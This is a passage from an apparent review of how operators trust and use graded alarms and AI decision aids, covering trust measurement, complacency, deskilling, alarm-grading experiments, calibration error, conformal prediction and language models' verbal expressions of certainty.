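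The main reply is that one session of behaviour can't show whether people will take up a system or abandon it. Participants in an experiment use the aid because the experimenter has switched it on. At work, people may be able to avoid it, silence it or ask their manager to remove it. Their attitude to the system might predict whether they do so, even if it doesn't predict how they respond to the next piece of advice. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found that trust correlated at .44 with how often people reported using generative AI. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, trust scores predicted intentions to use the system after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education, general trust in machines and how well the system behaved.

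This evidence only partly supports the reply. A correlation of .44 leaves about 80% of the variation in reported use unexplained, and frequent use may cause trust as well as result from it. Participants rated statements such as "I can trust the AI assistant" just before answering intention questions such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", so some agreement between the two was almost guaranteed. The paper calls for tests against actual behaviour, and neither study followed people long enough to see who stopped using the system. Still, the argument is sensible. Evaluators should judge correct use by what operators do, and ask about trust to get early warning of problems that a short test can't reveal.

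### A separate question for each stage

For a graded system, calibrated trust has to match what the system can do at every stage, and one rating for the whole system can't show whether it does. Suppose two operators work with the chemical-plant system described earlier, and an evaluator asks each of them what percentage of containers are faulty at each stage:

| Stage | Actually faulty | First operator's estimate | Second operator's estimate |
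|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 88% | 85% | 60% |
| Caution | 29% | 30% | 60% |
| Silence | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Both operators might give the system 5 out of 7 for overall trust. If misses and needless repairs are equally bad and nobody can check, the first operator will act only on alarms and make about 18 errors per 100 containers. The second will also act on cautions and make about 40. The second operator trusts alarms too little and cautions too much, so training that raised or lowered overall trust would correct one mistake and worsen the other.

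Evaluators can compare a percentage estimate directly with the PPV, which they can't do with a trust rating of 5 out of 7. People's estimates track the actual PPV, but imperfectly. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants overestimated a PPV of .1 and underestimated PPVs of .7 and .9.

A trust question for each stage is still worth asking, because operators can know the right percentage and dislike the system anyway. Wiczorek and Manzey asked separately about trust in the whole system, in its alarms and in its silence. Questions about cautions need particularly careful wording, because "I trust the cautions" could mean that cautions usually turn out to be true, or that the system is right to express doubt in those cases. Operators should rate an accurate caution with a PPV of .29 low in the first sense and high in the second.

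### After a failure

A single questionnaire at the end of a session can't show how trust changed during it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured trust on each of 40 trials in which 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen before. On each trial, they chose an image, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and then rated their trust.

Two effects influenced how people adjusted their trust in the aid. One was *outcome bias*, in which a mistake by the aid reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. The other was a *contrast effect*, in which the aid's performance affected trust more when it differed from the person's own, so good advice raised trust more if the person had been wrong at first. Trust therefore depends partly on luck and on the operator's own ability. Most cautions may be false even when the system is working as designed,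 so an operator who loses a little trust after each false one will end up trusting an accurate stage too little.

Trust can also recover. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, asked people to rate their trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator, and some of them experienced a malfunction. Trust rose with experience, and the malfunction lowered it only temporarily. Being predictable seems to matter more than being free of errors, since Drnec and colleagues report that most people will keep using automation with a steady error rate of up to about 30% if the errors are predictable.

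In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) used drivers' behaviour to measure recovery after a false alert. In a simulator, 80 drivers received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Either the first or the second alert was false. The researchers recorded how many seconds each driver delayed the emergency vehicle by not moving over in time.

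| Order of alerts | Delay at first true alert | Delay at second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| False, true, true | 8.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Drivers whose first alert was false responded much more slowly to the next one, but after a single true alert their delay fell to about the same level as the other group's. Weibull and colleagues did not include a group that received only true alerts, so it isn't clear whether a delay of 4 seconds is a full recovery. The drivers also didn't know beforehand that the car would give such alerts. Operators who had learned in training how often to expect a false alert might react less strongly to the first false one.

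### Complacency

Long error-free use creates the opposite risk, that operators stop watching. Drnec and colleagues describe *complacency* as suboptimal monitoring that harms the joint performance of person and machine. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to handle several flight-simulation tasks while automation monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was substantially worse than the other group at noticing the automation's failures. Complacency in this experiment depended on competing work, since people detected failures very well with either kind of automation when monitoring the engines was their only task.

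A missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. If a system's silence is wrong once in 1,300 cases and each check takes time from something important, a sensible operator will check rarely and will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, an evaluator has to compare how often operators check with how often they should, given the error rate, the time checks take and the harm a missed fault does. One practical test is to record checks over a long run without errors and then introduce a failure. Only the first failure is a fair test, because after that the operator knows to look for another. Each operator provides only one observation, so the test needs many of them.

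### Loss of unaided skill

Operators who rely on an aid for months may get worse at doing the job without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

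Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of unaided colonoscopies (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they worked without it.

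The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. He suggested that the extra workload might have reduced detection. In the later period, even with AI help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, lower than their unaided rate before. If the AI was helping as intended, loss of skill would not easily explain that, but busier doctors or healthier patients could explain both falls.

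Even if exposure to AI did cause the decline, three months of data aren't enough to tell whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Doctors who were only looking less carefully might recover as soon as they knew the AI was off for good, while those who had lost the skill would need practice. A stronger study would include centres that never introduced AI, keep the workload similar and retest the doctors after a period without AI. Until then, the colonoscopy result is a good reason to keep testing operators' unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI advice erodes that performance.

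### Workload and situation awareness

Two operators can both respond correctly to every stage while one of them is close to exhaustion. Researchers usually measure this difference in workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and the evaluator weights the ratings accordingly. Many researchers use the unweighted average instead.

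Workload ratings help evaluators interpret checking. If a graded system and a plain alarm lead to equally accurate decisions but the graded system is less tiring, it may have an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. However, people give these ratings afterward and for the whole task. Evaluators need to vary the number of cautions or measure performance on a second task to find out whether the cautions themselves are the burden.

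Operators can also obey an alarm without understanding what is happening. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests that understanding. The evaluator freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks questions with known answers. For a cockpit system, the evaluator might ask which cautions are active, what they imply about the engine and whether one is likely to become an alarm in the next few minutes. These questions test what the pilot has noticed, understood and predicted. A pilot who silenced a caution out of habit would probably fail all three, although a response log would show a prompt reaction. SAGAT depends on memory and interrupts the task, so it suits simulators rather than real flights or operating theatres.

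## Experiments comparing graded alerts with simple alarms

Researchers have been comparing graded alerts with simple alarms since 1988, usually by having people respond to alerts while doing another demanding task. Some experiments found a clear benefit from grades, others found none, and one small experiment from 2026 found harm. In theory, a graded system should never do worse than a simple alarm set at the graded system's lowest threshold, because operators who find the grades useless can treat every alert alike. However, people may misread the grades or give them attention that another task needs.

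### The cockpit experiments

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested their likelihood alarm display on people who did a tracking task while also watching four numbers on a screen and deciding whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. They concluded that graded alerts can improve how people divide their attention and need not add to the load on it, but they had only four participants. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe the results less favourably, reporting that the grades had no effect on tracking and improved performance on the second task only when tracking was difficult.

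Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. With the plain alert, the border of the display turned red or a voice announced "conflict conflict". The three-level alert added an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft passing at 3 or 4 miles, which were the hardest to judge. In the first experiment the plain alert made as many misses as false alerts, and in the second it made four false alerts for every miss.

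The third level did not generally make pilots faster or more accurate in either experiment. In the first, tracking was slightly worse with three levels than with two (an average error of 282 compared with 265). In the second, when tracking was difficult, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with graded alerts and responded more slowly to the visual ones.

One reason for this may be that pilots learned hardly anything more from a top-level (red) alert on the three-level display than from a plain alert. In the published counts, 78% of plain alerts and 81% of top-level alerts were true in the first experiment, compared with 72% and 71% in the second. Wiczorek and Manzey raise a different objection, that the levels represented distance between aircraft and so resembled the stages of a developing event more than grades of likelihood.

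Colcombe reports similar results in a dissertation on four experiments with this kind of display. Lowering the alert threshold harmed people's performance on their other tasks, and three-stage alerts did not make up for this.

### A rare problem and a very good sensor

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found a much clearer benefit. Thirty students managed a simulated aircraft's resources and, for part of the time, steered it by hand. An alarm system on a second screen monitored the engines. In each half-hour session it caught all 18 engine problems but gave 82 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms were true.

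Each student worked with a plain alarm in one session and a graded version in the other. The graded version gave 16 alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 cautions, 4 of them true. Students responded to an alert by calling up the oil temperature and pressure, so the response rates below measure how often they checked those readings after an alert.

| | Plain alarm | Graded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts checked | 56% | 80% |
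| False alerts checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alerts checked | 54% | 37% |

With the plain alarm, true and false alerts looked and sounded the same, and students were about as likely to check one as the other. Judging from the averages, students using the graded system checked about 96% of alarms and 25% of cautions. They left roughly 4 real problems unchecked per session, compared with 8 with the plain alarm, and the difference was larger when the workload was high.

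Neither pattern was ideal. Under the scoring that Bustamante and Bliss used, checking was worthwhile if more than about one alert in seven was true, assuming that the student then read the engine data correctly. Students should therefore have checked every plain alarm, and with the graded system they should have checked every alarm and ignored the cautions. (This leaves out whatever the checks cost them on their other tasks.)

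The sensor in this experiment was unusually good, with a d′ of almost 4, so the top stage caught 14 of the 18 real problems and gave only 2 false alarms. A weaker sensor would have left more real problems among the cautions, which people tend to ignore.

### Graded alerts with and without checking

The chemical-plant system described earlier comes from a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, which used a weaker sensor. They divided 60 people into four groups. Two groups had a plain alarm that sounded for 68 of every 100 containers, and two had the graded system, which divided the same 68 alerts into 16 alarms and 52 cautions. One group with each system could open an image of the container to check whether it was faulty. Everyone also did arithmetic to order chemicals. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container.

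Among people who could not check, those with the graded system acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of cautions. Those with the plain alarm acted on 67% of alerts (70% elsewhere in the paper, which changes the results below very little). These rates are enough to estimate the number of errors, assuming that people could not tell true alerts from false ones within a stage and did nothing when the system gave no alert.

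| Per 100 containers | Missed faults | Needless repairs | All errors | Fewest errors achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | 10.6 | 26.1 | 37 | 30 |
| Graded alerts | 11.5 | 13.4 | 25 | 18 |

People with graded alerts made fewer errors than people with simple alarms because the system gave them better information. Both groups used their information about equally well, and each made about seven more errors than they would have with the best possible use of it.

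The 67% response rate to the plain alarm was too high under the experiment's scoring. Only 43% of the plain alerts were true and both kinds of error lost the same number of points, so people would have done best to ignore the alarm completely. Wiczorek and Manzey instead describe the response rate as insufficient compliance and a classic cry-wolf effect. That description could well be right in a real plant, where a missed fault might be far worse than a needless repair.

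They also write that graded alerts reduced both misses and needless repairs, but the published response rates support only the second claim. Graded alerts roughly halved needless repairs, but missed faults stayed at about 11 per 100 containers because people ignored most cautions, which covered half of all faults. If a miss were ten times as bad as a needless repair, the weighted totals would be nearly equal, at 132 for the plain alarm and 128 for the graded one.

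When people could check an image, they made equally few errors with both systems, as one would expect if the image always reveals the truth. People with the plain alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the graded system checked 92% of cautions but only 37% of alarms, and obeyed the other 63% without checking. They made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for people with the plain alarm.

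People with graded alerts also completed more arithmetic orders. Wiczorek and Manzey say that the option to check reduced arithmetic performance only for people with the plain alarm, but its effect did not differ detectably between the two systems (F = 0.35). The safer conclusion is that graded alerts helped about equally whether or not people could check. Even that benefit is uncertain, because two later experiments with the same simulation found no difference in arithmetic performance.

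People trusted the graded system more than the plain alarm. Among those who could check alerts, however, trust in the graded system fell during the session, while trust in the plain alarm rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this happened because people with graded alerts mostly checked cautions, which were usually false. The checking data support this explanation. Although the two systems' sensors were equally accurate, about 35% of the alerts checked by people with the graded system were true, compared with 43% for people with the plain alarm.

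### Adding a stage or raising the threshold

If people ignore most cautions, designers could split the cautions into stronger and weaker ones so that people ignore only those least likely to be true. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 44 students, who could not check whether an alert was true. One group had a plain alarm, one had a three-stage system, and one had a four-stage system. The four-stage system gave 18 stronger cautions, half of them true, and 34 weaker ones, 18% of them true.

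Students using the four-stage system acted on all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 stronger cautions and 1 of the 34 weaker cautions. Those using the three-stage system acted on all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 cautions, and those using the plain alarm acted on 38 of its 68 alerts. The four-stage system led to significantly fewer errors than the three-stage system, which led to fewer than the plain alarm. As in the 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, students made fewer needless repairs, but the number of misses did not change significantly.

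These responses fit the possibility that the students were using the four stages as a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a fourth group with a plain alarm that sounded only for a stronger caution or above. About 69% of this stricter alarm's alerts were true, compared with 43% for the usual lenient alarm.

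Users of the strict alarm had significantly fewer misses and a higher joint d′ than each of the other groups. The four-stage system led to a significantly higher d′ than the lenient alarm, but the three-stage system did not, and the two graded systems did not differ significantly from each other. Of the 14 people who used the four-stage system, 10 ignored at least 90% of the weaker cautions.

The alarm that missed the most faults by itself led to the fewest misses overall. The table shows why by combining the response rates from the 44-student experiment with the strict alarm from Zirk and colleagues. The figures are estimates per 100 containers, calculated as before.

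| System | Faults missed by the system | Faults missed by system and person together | Needless repairs | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient plain alarm | 1 | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Three stages | 1 | 13 | 11 | 23 |
| Four stages | 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Strict plain alarm | 7 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

Everyone with the strict alarm obeyed all or nearly all of its alarms and did nothing when it was silent, so they added almost no errors to the system's own. With the lenient alarm, the system missed only one fault, but people missed 13 more by ignoring true alerts. A perfectly rational user of either graded system could have matched the strict alarm's 18 errors. The strict alarm made the best policy obvious, because people readily obey an alarm that is right about two times in three.

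Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Wiczorek and Manzey cite a 2009 experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante in which a graded system with a lenient first threshold did no better than a plain alarm that tended to miss events. Zirk and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff on identifying friends and foes using systems with four, six or eight stages. The four- and eight-stage systems beat a plain alarm, but the graded systems did not differ significantly from one another.

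Wickens and Colcombe's pilots detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better in the second experiment, which used the lower threshold. This seems to contradict the chemical plant results, but about 70% of the plain alerts in the second experiment were true, much the same share as for the "strict" alarm in the chemical plant. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit of a lower threshold would continue if most alerts were false. Together, the two sets of experiments favour a plain alarm whose alerts are true about 70% of the time, at least for tasks like these.

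### Why designers still avoid alarms that miss events

Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers will adopt the strict alarm. Engineers prefer systems that fail safe, and a manufacturer might be held responsible for an event that its alarm missed. If an operator ignores a true alarm, the manufacturer can at least point out that the alarm sounded. Zirk and colleagues therefore suggest four stages as a compromise, since the system still flags nearly every fault and people still obey its alarms.

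Designers also have a better reason than avoiding blame for choosing a lenient alarm. If operators always obeyed the alarm, they would miss 1 fault and make 39 needless repairs per 100 containers with the lenient one, compared with 7 and 11 with the strict one. The lenient alarm would be better whenever a miss was more than about five times as bad as a needless repair, as it often is in aviation or medicine. This argument fails only if operators ignore many of the lenient alarm's warnings, as the students did.

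The students had good reason to ignore the lenient alarm, because both errors carried the same penalty. The strict alarm's threshold was close to the best one for those penalties, so the experiment was likely to favour the strict alarm. Zirk and colleagues show convincingly that people waste the information in a lenient alarm when misses and needless repairs are equally bad. Their experiment cannot show whether people would waste as much if a miss were ten times worse than a needless repair.

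The objection to strict alarms may not apply in medicine. A patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher threshold may only delay an alarm instead of preventing it. Zirk and colleagues suggest that this could reduce false alarms without leaving more events undetected.

### When the raw data can mislead

Checking an image gave a clear answer in the chemical plant experiment, but real evidence is often ambiguous. Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues deliberately made it ambiguous in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (2012). Sixty students controlled a simulated water system while watching for two faults, a steam-line break and a ruptured steam-generator tube. When both faults occurred together, the first could make the readings for the second misleading. For each fault, students had either a plain alarm that was right half the time or a three-state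 alarm, whose alarms were true 90% of the time and whose cautions were true 10% of the time.

Ragsdale and colleagues scored how well the students told faults from normal conditions, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before they looked at the readings for the steam-line break, students scored .92 with the three-state alert and .47 with the two-state alarm. We can learn little about people from that gap, because nobody could have beaten chance by using the two-state alarm. Faults were present on half of the 40 occasions, and the alarm never missed one but was right only half the time, so it must have sounded on every occasion and carried no information.

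Students' diagnoses after seeing the readings scored higher with three states than with two. For the steam-line break, where the readings were reliable, the scores were .97 and .92. For the ruptured tube, they were .76 and .66. The advantage of three states was greater when the readings might be misleading. A grade can therefore help someone interpret the evidence as well as decide whether to look at it.

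Students with a three-state alarm for the steam-line break tended not to check for the break when the alert was only a caution. They therefore did not always know whether it had occurred, which they needed to know to interpret the alarm for the second fault. An evaluator who tested each alarm separately would miss this side effect of graded alerts.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that graded alerts were worse than simple ones when the aid was very accurate. In a laboratory simulation of a subway checkpoint, 18 graduate students looked for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. The simple version of a simulated aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. The aid judged 70%, 80% or 90% of bags correctly, with six students at each level, and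 each student used both versions.

When the machine was 70% or 80% accurate, students' performance did not differ significantly between plain and graded labels. At 90%, students with plain labels reached a d′ about 11% higher than the machine's own 2.56. With graded labels, the same students averaged 1.87, so they would have done better to follow the machine without looking at the images. Zhou suggests that finer grades add little when a system is nearly always right, and that the extra messages cause stress and confusion.

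The result is hard to explain that way at 90% reliability, because only 16 bags in every 100 carried an uncertain label. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" label and tossed a coin for the other 16 bags would have a d′ of about 2.4. Mistakes on those 16 bags alone could lower d′ to 1.87 only if students got nearly all of them wrong. Either the uncertain labels also made people doubt the certain ones, which would be an important finding, or six people happened to produce an unusual result.

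Six people per group are too few to decide between these explanations. The interaction between the kind of advice and its reliability was statistically significant (p = .007), but in groups this small, a couple of students having a bad session could change the average considerably. Zhou also reports recruiting 21 students but explains the exclusion of only one. That student was excluded for being less accurate than the machine, which is a questionable reason in an experiment that compares people with the machine. The result justifies testing graded advice on highly accurate systems, but is too weak to justify rejecting graded advice.

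### Which likelihood figure to display

A system can also attach a number to its advice, and the choice of number affects people's behaviour. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 students keep a swarm of simulated drones on course while a detector looked for people in the drones' photographs. Students could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the steering display to check the photographs. Each student used two detectors, one more accurate than the other.

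All three groups used the same detectors but saw different figures about their accuracy. For the less accurate detector, one group learned that its alarms were right 54% of the time and its silences 92% (the predictive values). Another learned that it was right 74% of the time overall. The third learned that it caught 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of safe cases (the hit and correct-rejection rates).

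| Figure displayed | Silences left unchecked, less accurate detector | Silences left unchecked, more accurate detector | Total score, less accurate detector | Total score, more accurate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than either of the other groups. They detected threats about as well but steered worse, because they kept leaving the steering task to check photographs that the detector had cleared. Unlike predictive values, a hit rate has to be combined with the base rate to be used properly, and nobody had told the students the base rate.

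The choice of figure had no significant effect on students' trust or on how often they obeyed alarms without checking. Some students said steering was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs, so the experiment may understate how much a good figure would help people with a more engaging main task.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if 92% of silences are right, a person should leave 92% of them unchecked. This is probability matching, whereas maximizing the expected score means checking all silences or none. With the less accurate detector, 2 silences in 26 hid a threat, and a correct detection earned at most 5 points, so a check was worth at most about 0.4 points on average. Checking none was probably best. The students who saw predictive values also came closest to checking none, so the practical conclusion stands.

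Displaying likelihood does not always help. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, rings around sonar signals showed how likely a target was but did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise. A displayed predictive value also becomes wrong if the base rate changes.

### When grading helps

Arranging the experiments by how often the plain alarm was right makes them easier to reconcile. The percentages below come from the published settings, and "top stage" means the alarm stage of the graded system.

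| Task | Plain alarms that were true | Top-stage alarms that were true | Real events given a top-stage alarm | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine monitoring | 18% | 88% | 78% | More real problems checked, fewer false ones |
| Chemical plant, no checking | 43% | 88% | 47% | Fewer needless repairs |
| Nuclear simulation | 50% | 90% | 90% | Better diagnosis |
| Baggage, 70% reliable aid | 50% | 69% | 30% | No clear difference |
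| Baggage, 80% reliable aid | 63% | 77% | 57% | No clear difference |
| Cockpit traffic, more false alerts than misses | 72% | 71% | 70% | No general benefit, some costs |
| Cockpit traffic, equal errors | 78% | 81% | 64% | No general benefit, worse tracking |
| Baggage, 90% reliable aid | 79% | 89% | 80% | Lower accuracy |

Grading helped when the plain alarm was wrong at least half the time and the top stage was right about nine times in ten. People could then sensibly obey the top stage with confidence, but not the plain alarm. When most plain alarms were true, people had less to gain from grades. The experiments differ in many other ways, and most used students, so this pattern is a hypothesis to test on real operators.

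Even with a reliable top stage, people can miss events if most real ones fall below that stage. In the chemical plant, fewer than half of the faults produced an alarm, and people ignored most cautions, so misses hardly changed. In engine monitoring, more than three-quarters of the problems produced an alarm, and unchecked problems fell by about half. Designers who want fewer misses should therefore consider how many real events reach the top stage, as well as how often its alarms are correct.

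How much grades help also depends on operators' access to other evidence. If a check is quick and always reveals the truth, grades can save some checks but can do little to improve accuracy. They can help more when operators cannot check or when the data may mislead them, as in the nuclear simulation. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek and colleagues found that making checks more demanding did not produce a benefit from grades, and that changing the proportions of alarms and cautions did not affect performance.

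Even where graded alerts beat a lenient plain alarm, a stricter plain alarm may do as well or better. In theory, grades help most, compared with any single threshold, when the seriousness of a miss varies from case to case. None of the experiments in the table tested this, since each kept its payoffs or instructions constant. A fair test would vary the penalty for a miss during the session, tell participants the current penalty, and compare graded alerts with the best single threshold for the whole session.

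## AI systems that state their confidence or decline to advise

The systems in the alarm experiments graded a single sensor reading by comparing it with fixed thresholds. An AI system that classifies images or answers questions chooses among several answers, so designers can have it express doubt in more ways. Suppose an AI uses X-ray images to classify welds for an inspector, labeling each weld as sound, cracked, porous or contaminated with slag.

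| How the system produces a grade | What the inspector might see | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a probability into bands | "Crack, high confidence" | Follow the advice if answers in that band are right more often than the inspector would be |
| Lists every answer that passes a threshold | "Crack or slag" | Choose from the list using other evidence, remembering that the true answer is sometimes missing |
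| Puts its certainty into words | "I think this is a crack" | Learn how often answers with that wording are right, then treat the wording as a band |
| Abstains | "No advice available" | Judge the weld unaided, and don't treat the missing advice as an all-clear |

These responses assume that all errors are equally bad. If a missed crack is much worse than a needless repair, the cost rule described earlier applies to these grades as it does to alarms and cautions.

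### Confidence bands and calibration error

Most classifiers calculate a score for each possible answer, and designers turn the highest score into a label. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, averages the trees' probabilities to get the score. A neural network usually converts its final outputs into numbers that add up to 1. Neither calculation guarantees that answers with a score of .95 will be right 95% of the time.

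*Calibration error* measures the mismatch. Evaluators group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

Suppose the weld system gives these 100 answers:

| Label | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
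|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| Medium | 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points |
| Low | 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

The calibration error is (.4 × 15) + (.4 × 5) + (.2 × 5), or 9 percentage points.

An inspector who would get 34 of the 40 high-confidence images right (85%) should use their own answers on those images if the only alternative is to use the AI's. But the AI's stated confidence is 95%, so a sensible inspector who believes it will use the AI's answers and get only 32 right. Training the inspector would not fix this, because they responded correctly to the confidence they were shown, which was too high.

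Confidence labels can have a low calibration error without being useful. If the system labelled all 100 answers "72% confident", its calibration error would be zero because 72 of them are right, but the inspector couldn't tell which ones to question. Evaluators should therefore also report how much accuracy differs between confidence bands. If inspectors form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, evaluators should also report how often the AI is right when the two disagree. It is usually right less often in these cases than in the band as a whole.

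### When the confidence is misplaced

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of misleading confidence labels on 272 people. Participants judged whether someone in California earned more than $80,000, based on a table of personal details. The AI was right in 80% of the 40 cases. The researchers chose its errors so that half had suitably low confidence (below 80%) and half had misleadingly high confidence. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's answers, and one also saw its confidence in each answer.

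When the AI was wrong and overconfident, people who saw its confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following it, compared with people who saw only its answers. When it was wrong but suitably unsure, they had 0.6 times the odds. The published coefficients imply roughly these rates for a participant of average age who got seven or eight of the ten practice cases right:

| AI's answer | Followed by people who saw only the answer | Followed by people who also saw the confidence |
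|---|---|---|
| Right | 92% | 96% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 63% | 51% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 84% | 94% |

These estimates closely reproduce the two groups' average scores of 79.0% and 82.5%. The two effects on wrong answers nearly cancelled out, so people followed about 72% of wrong answers with confidence labels and 74% without them. People with labels scored higher almost entirely because they followed right answers more often.

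Even without labels, people followed the overconfident wrong answers more often than the other wrong ones. Those answers probably looked convincing to people too, which makes such errors especially hard to catch.

Behzad and colleagues chose how many errors carried high confidence, so their experiment shows how people respond to such errors but not how often a real system would make them. The confidence group scored significantly higher than the group without AI (78.0%). The researchers did not report a test comparing the confidence group with the group that saw only the answers, and the published standard errors suggest the result would have been of borderline significance.

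Two other groups saw different figures. One saw only the AI's overall accuracy, 80%, which can't help anyone decide which answers to reject. This group averaged 79.6%. The other also saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, which the researchers worked out with a second model trained to find the AI's mistakes. That group averaged 81.5% and responded to wrong answers in much the same way as the confidence group.

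### Lists with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* produces a list of answers that contains the right one with a known frequency. The designer needs past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. With 99 past weld images and a target of 90%, the method works like this:

1. For each image, note the probability that the model gave to the true classification.
2. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be .15.
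3. For each new image, list every classification with a probability of at least .15.

If the new images are like the past ones, the lists will contain the true classification at least 90% of the time on average. If the model gives an image probabilities of .80 for a crack, .12 for slag, .05 for pores and .03 for a sound weld, the list is just "crack". If the probabilities are .45, .30, .20 and .05, the list is "crack, slag or pores". A longer list works somewhat like a caution, and it also shows the inspector which possibilities to examine.

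The guarantee applies to the average across all images, so coverage can still be poor for a rare defect. If 5% of welds are cracked, the system could omit the true answer for half of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by including it for about 92% of the other welds. An inspector who assumed that "90% coverage" applied to cracked welds would be badly misled.

The benefit of a list depends on how people use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an "expert verifier", who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a "random guesser", who picks from the list at random. With three-item lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the verifier would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. A real person would probably fall somewhere between them, and could occasionally have good reason to choose an answer that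 isn't on the list.

Simulations can't show which strategy people adopt. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a deep understanding of these lists of possible answers as decision aids, even though the lists are popular. It also warns against using a single experiment to decide which level of coverage works best for people in general. Evaluators can at least record accuracy for each list length and how often people choose an answer outside the list.

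### Words of certainty

Language models can express doubt in ordinary language, but a phrase such as "I think" does not correspond to a fixed probability. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to include a phrase of certainty or uncertainty in their answers to multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They classified each phrase as weak, moderate or strong.

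GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, which expressed near-absolute certainty (such as "I am 100% sure it is"), were wrong about 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It got roughly 22% of all the questions wrong, so its strongly worded answers were slightly more reliable than its answers overall, but much less reliable than they sounded. Strongly worded answers from two Llama 3.1 models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. Those models' accuracy was about the same whatever the wording, so the correct response was to ignore the wording. Newer models may have different error rates, so evaluators need to measure the model that their operators use.

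People can also interpret hedges differently in different languages. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones, which fits the greater use of hedging in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Ignoring a hedge is sensible if it is only a convention, but dangerous if the model is more likely to be wrong when it hedges.

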